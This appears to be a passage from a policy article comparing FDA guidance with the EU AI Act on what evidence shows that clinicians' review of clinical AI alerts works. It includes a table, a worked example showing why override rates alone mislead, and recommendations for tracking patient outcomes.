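| Possible evidence | FDA guidance on the exemption | Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act |
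|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the model alone | Developers should describe validation results | Covered elsewhere in the Act |
| Whether clinicians can understand the output | Usability testing may be necessary "in some cases" | Overseers must be competent and trained, but no test is specified |
| How often clinicians override the system | Not requested | An override must be possible, but no rate is requested |
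| Time spent on each review | Not requested, though urgent uses do not qualify | Overseers need support, but there is no minimum time |
| Correct alerts that clinicians dismissed | Not requested | Not requested |
| Patients whom the model and clinicians both missed | Not requested | Not requested |

The AI Act's monitoring and logging requirements could help hospitals collect some of this evidence. But a log of scores and alerts won't show whether review works unless the hospital also records what the clinician decided and what happened to the patient.

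Asking only for an override rate would not be much better. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 alerts, of which 300 are true, and its reviewers close 700. If they judge every case correctly, they close only the 700 false alerts. If they close alerts at random, they close about 490 false ones and 210 true ones. The override rate is 70% in both cases, so a regulator would also need to know how many patients with closed alerts went on to deteriorate.

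Hospitals can collect this information, as Johns Hopkins did by recording clinicians' answers to its sepsis alerts. *From model failure to system harm* recommends that hospitals also test how clinicians respond to incorrect advice, and then monitor treatment, waiting times and outcomes for different groups of patients. It suggests that hospitals decide in advance what would make them change the threshold, add staff or withdraw the system.
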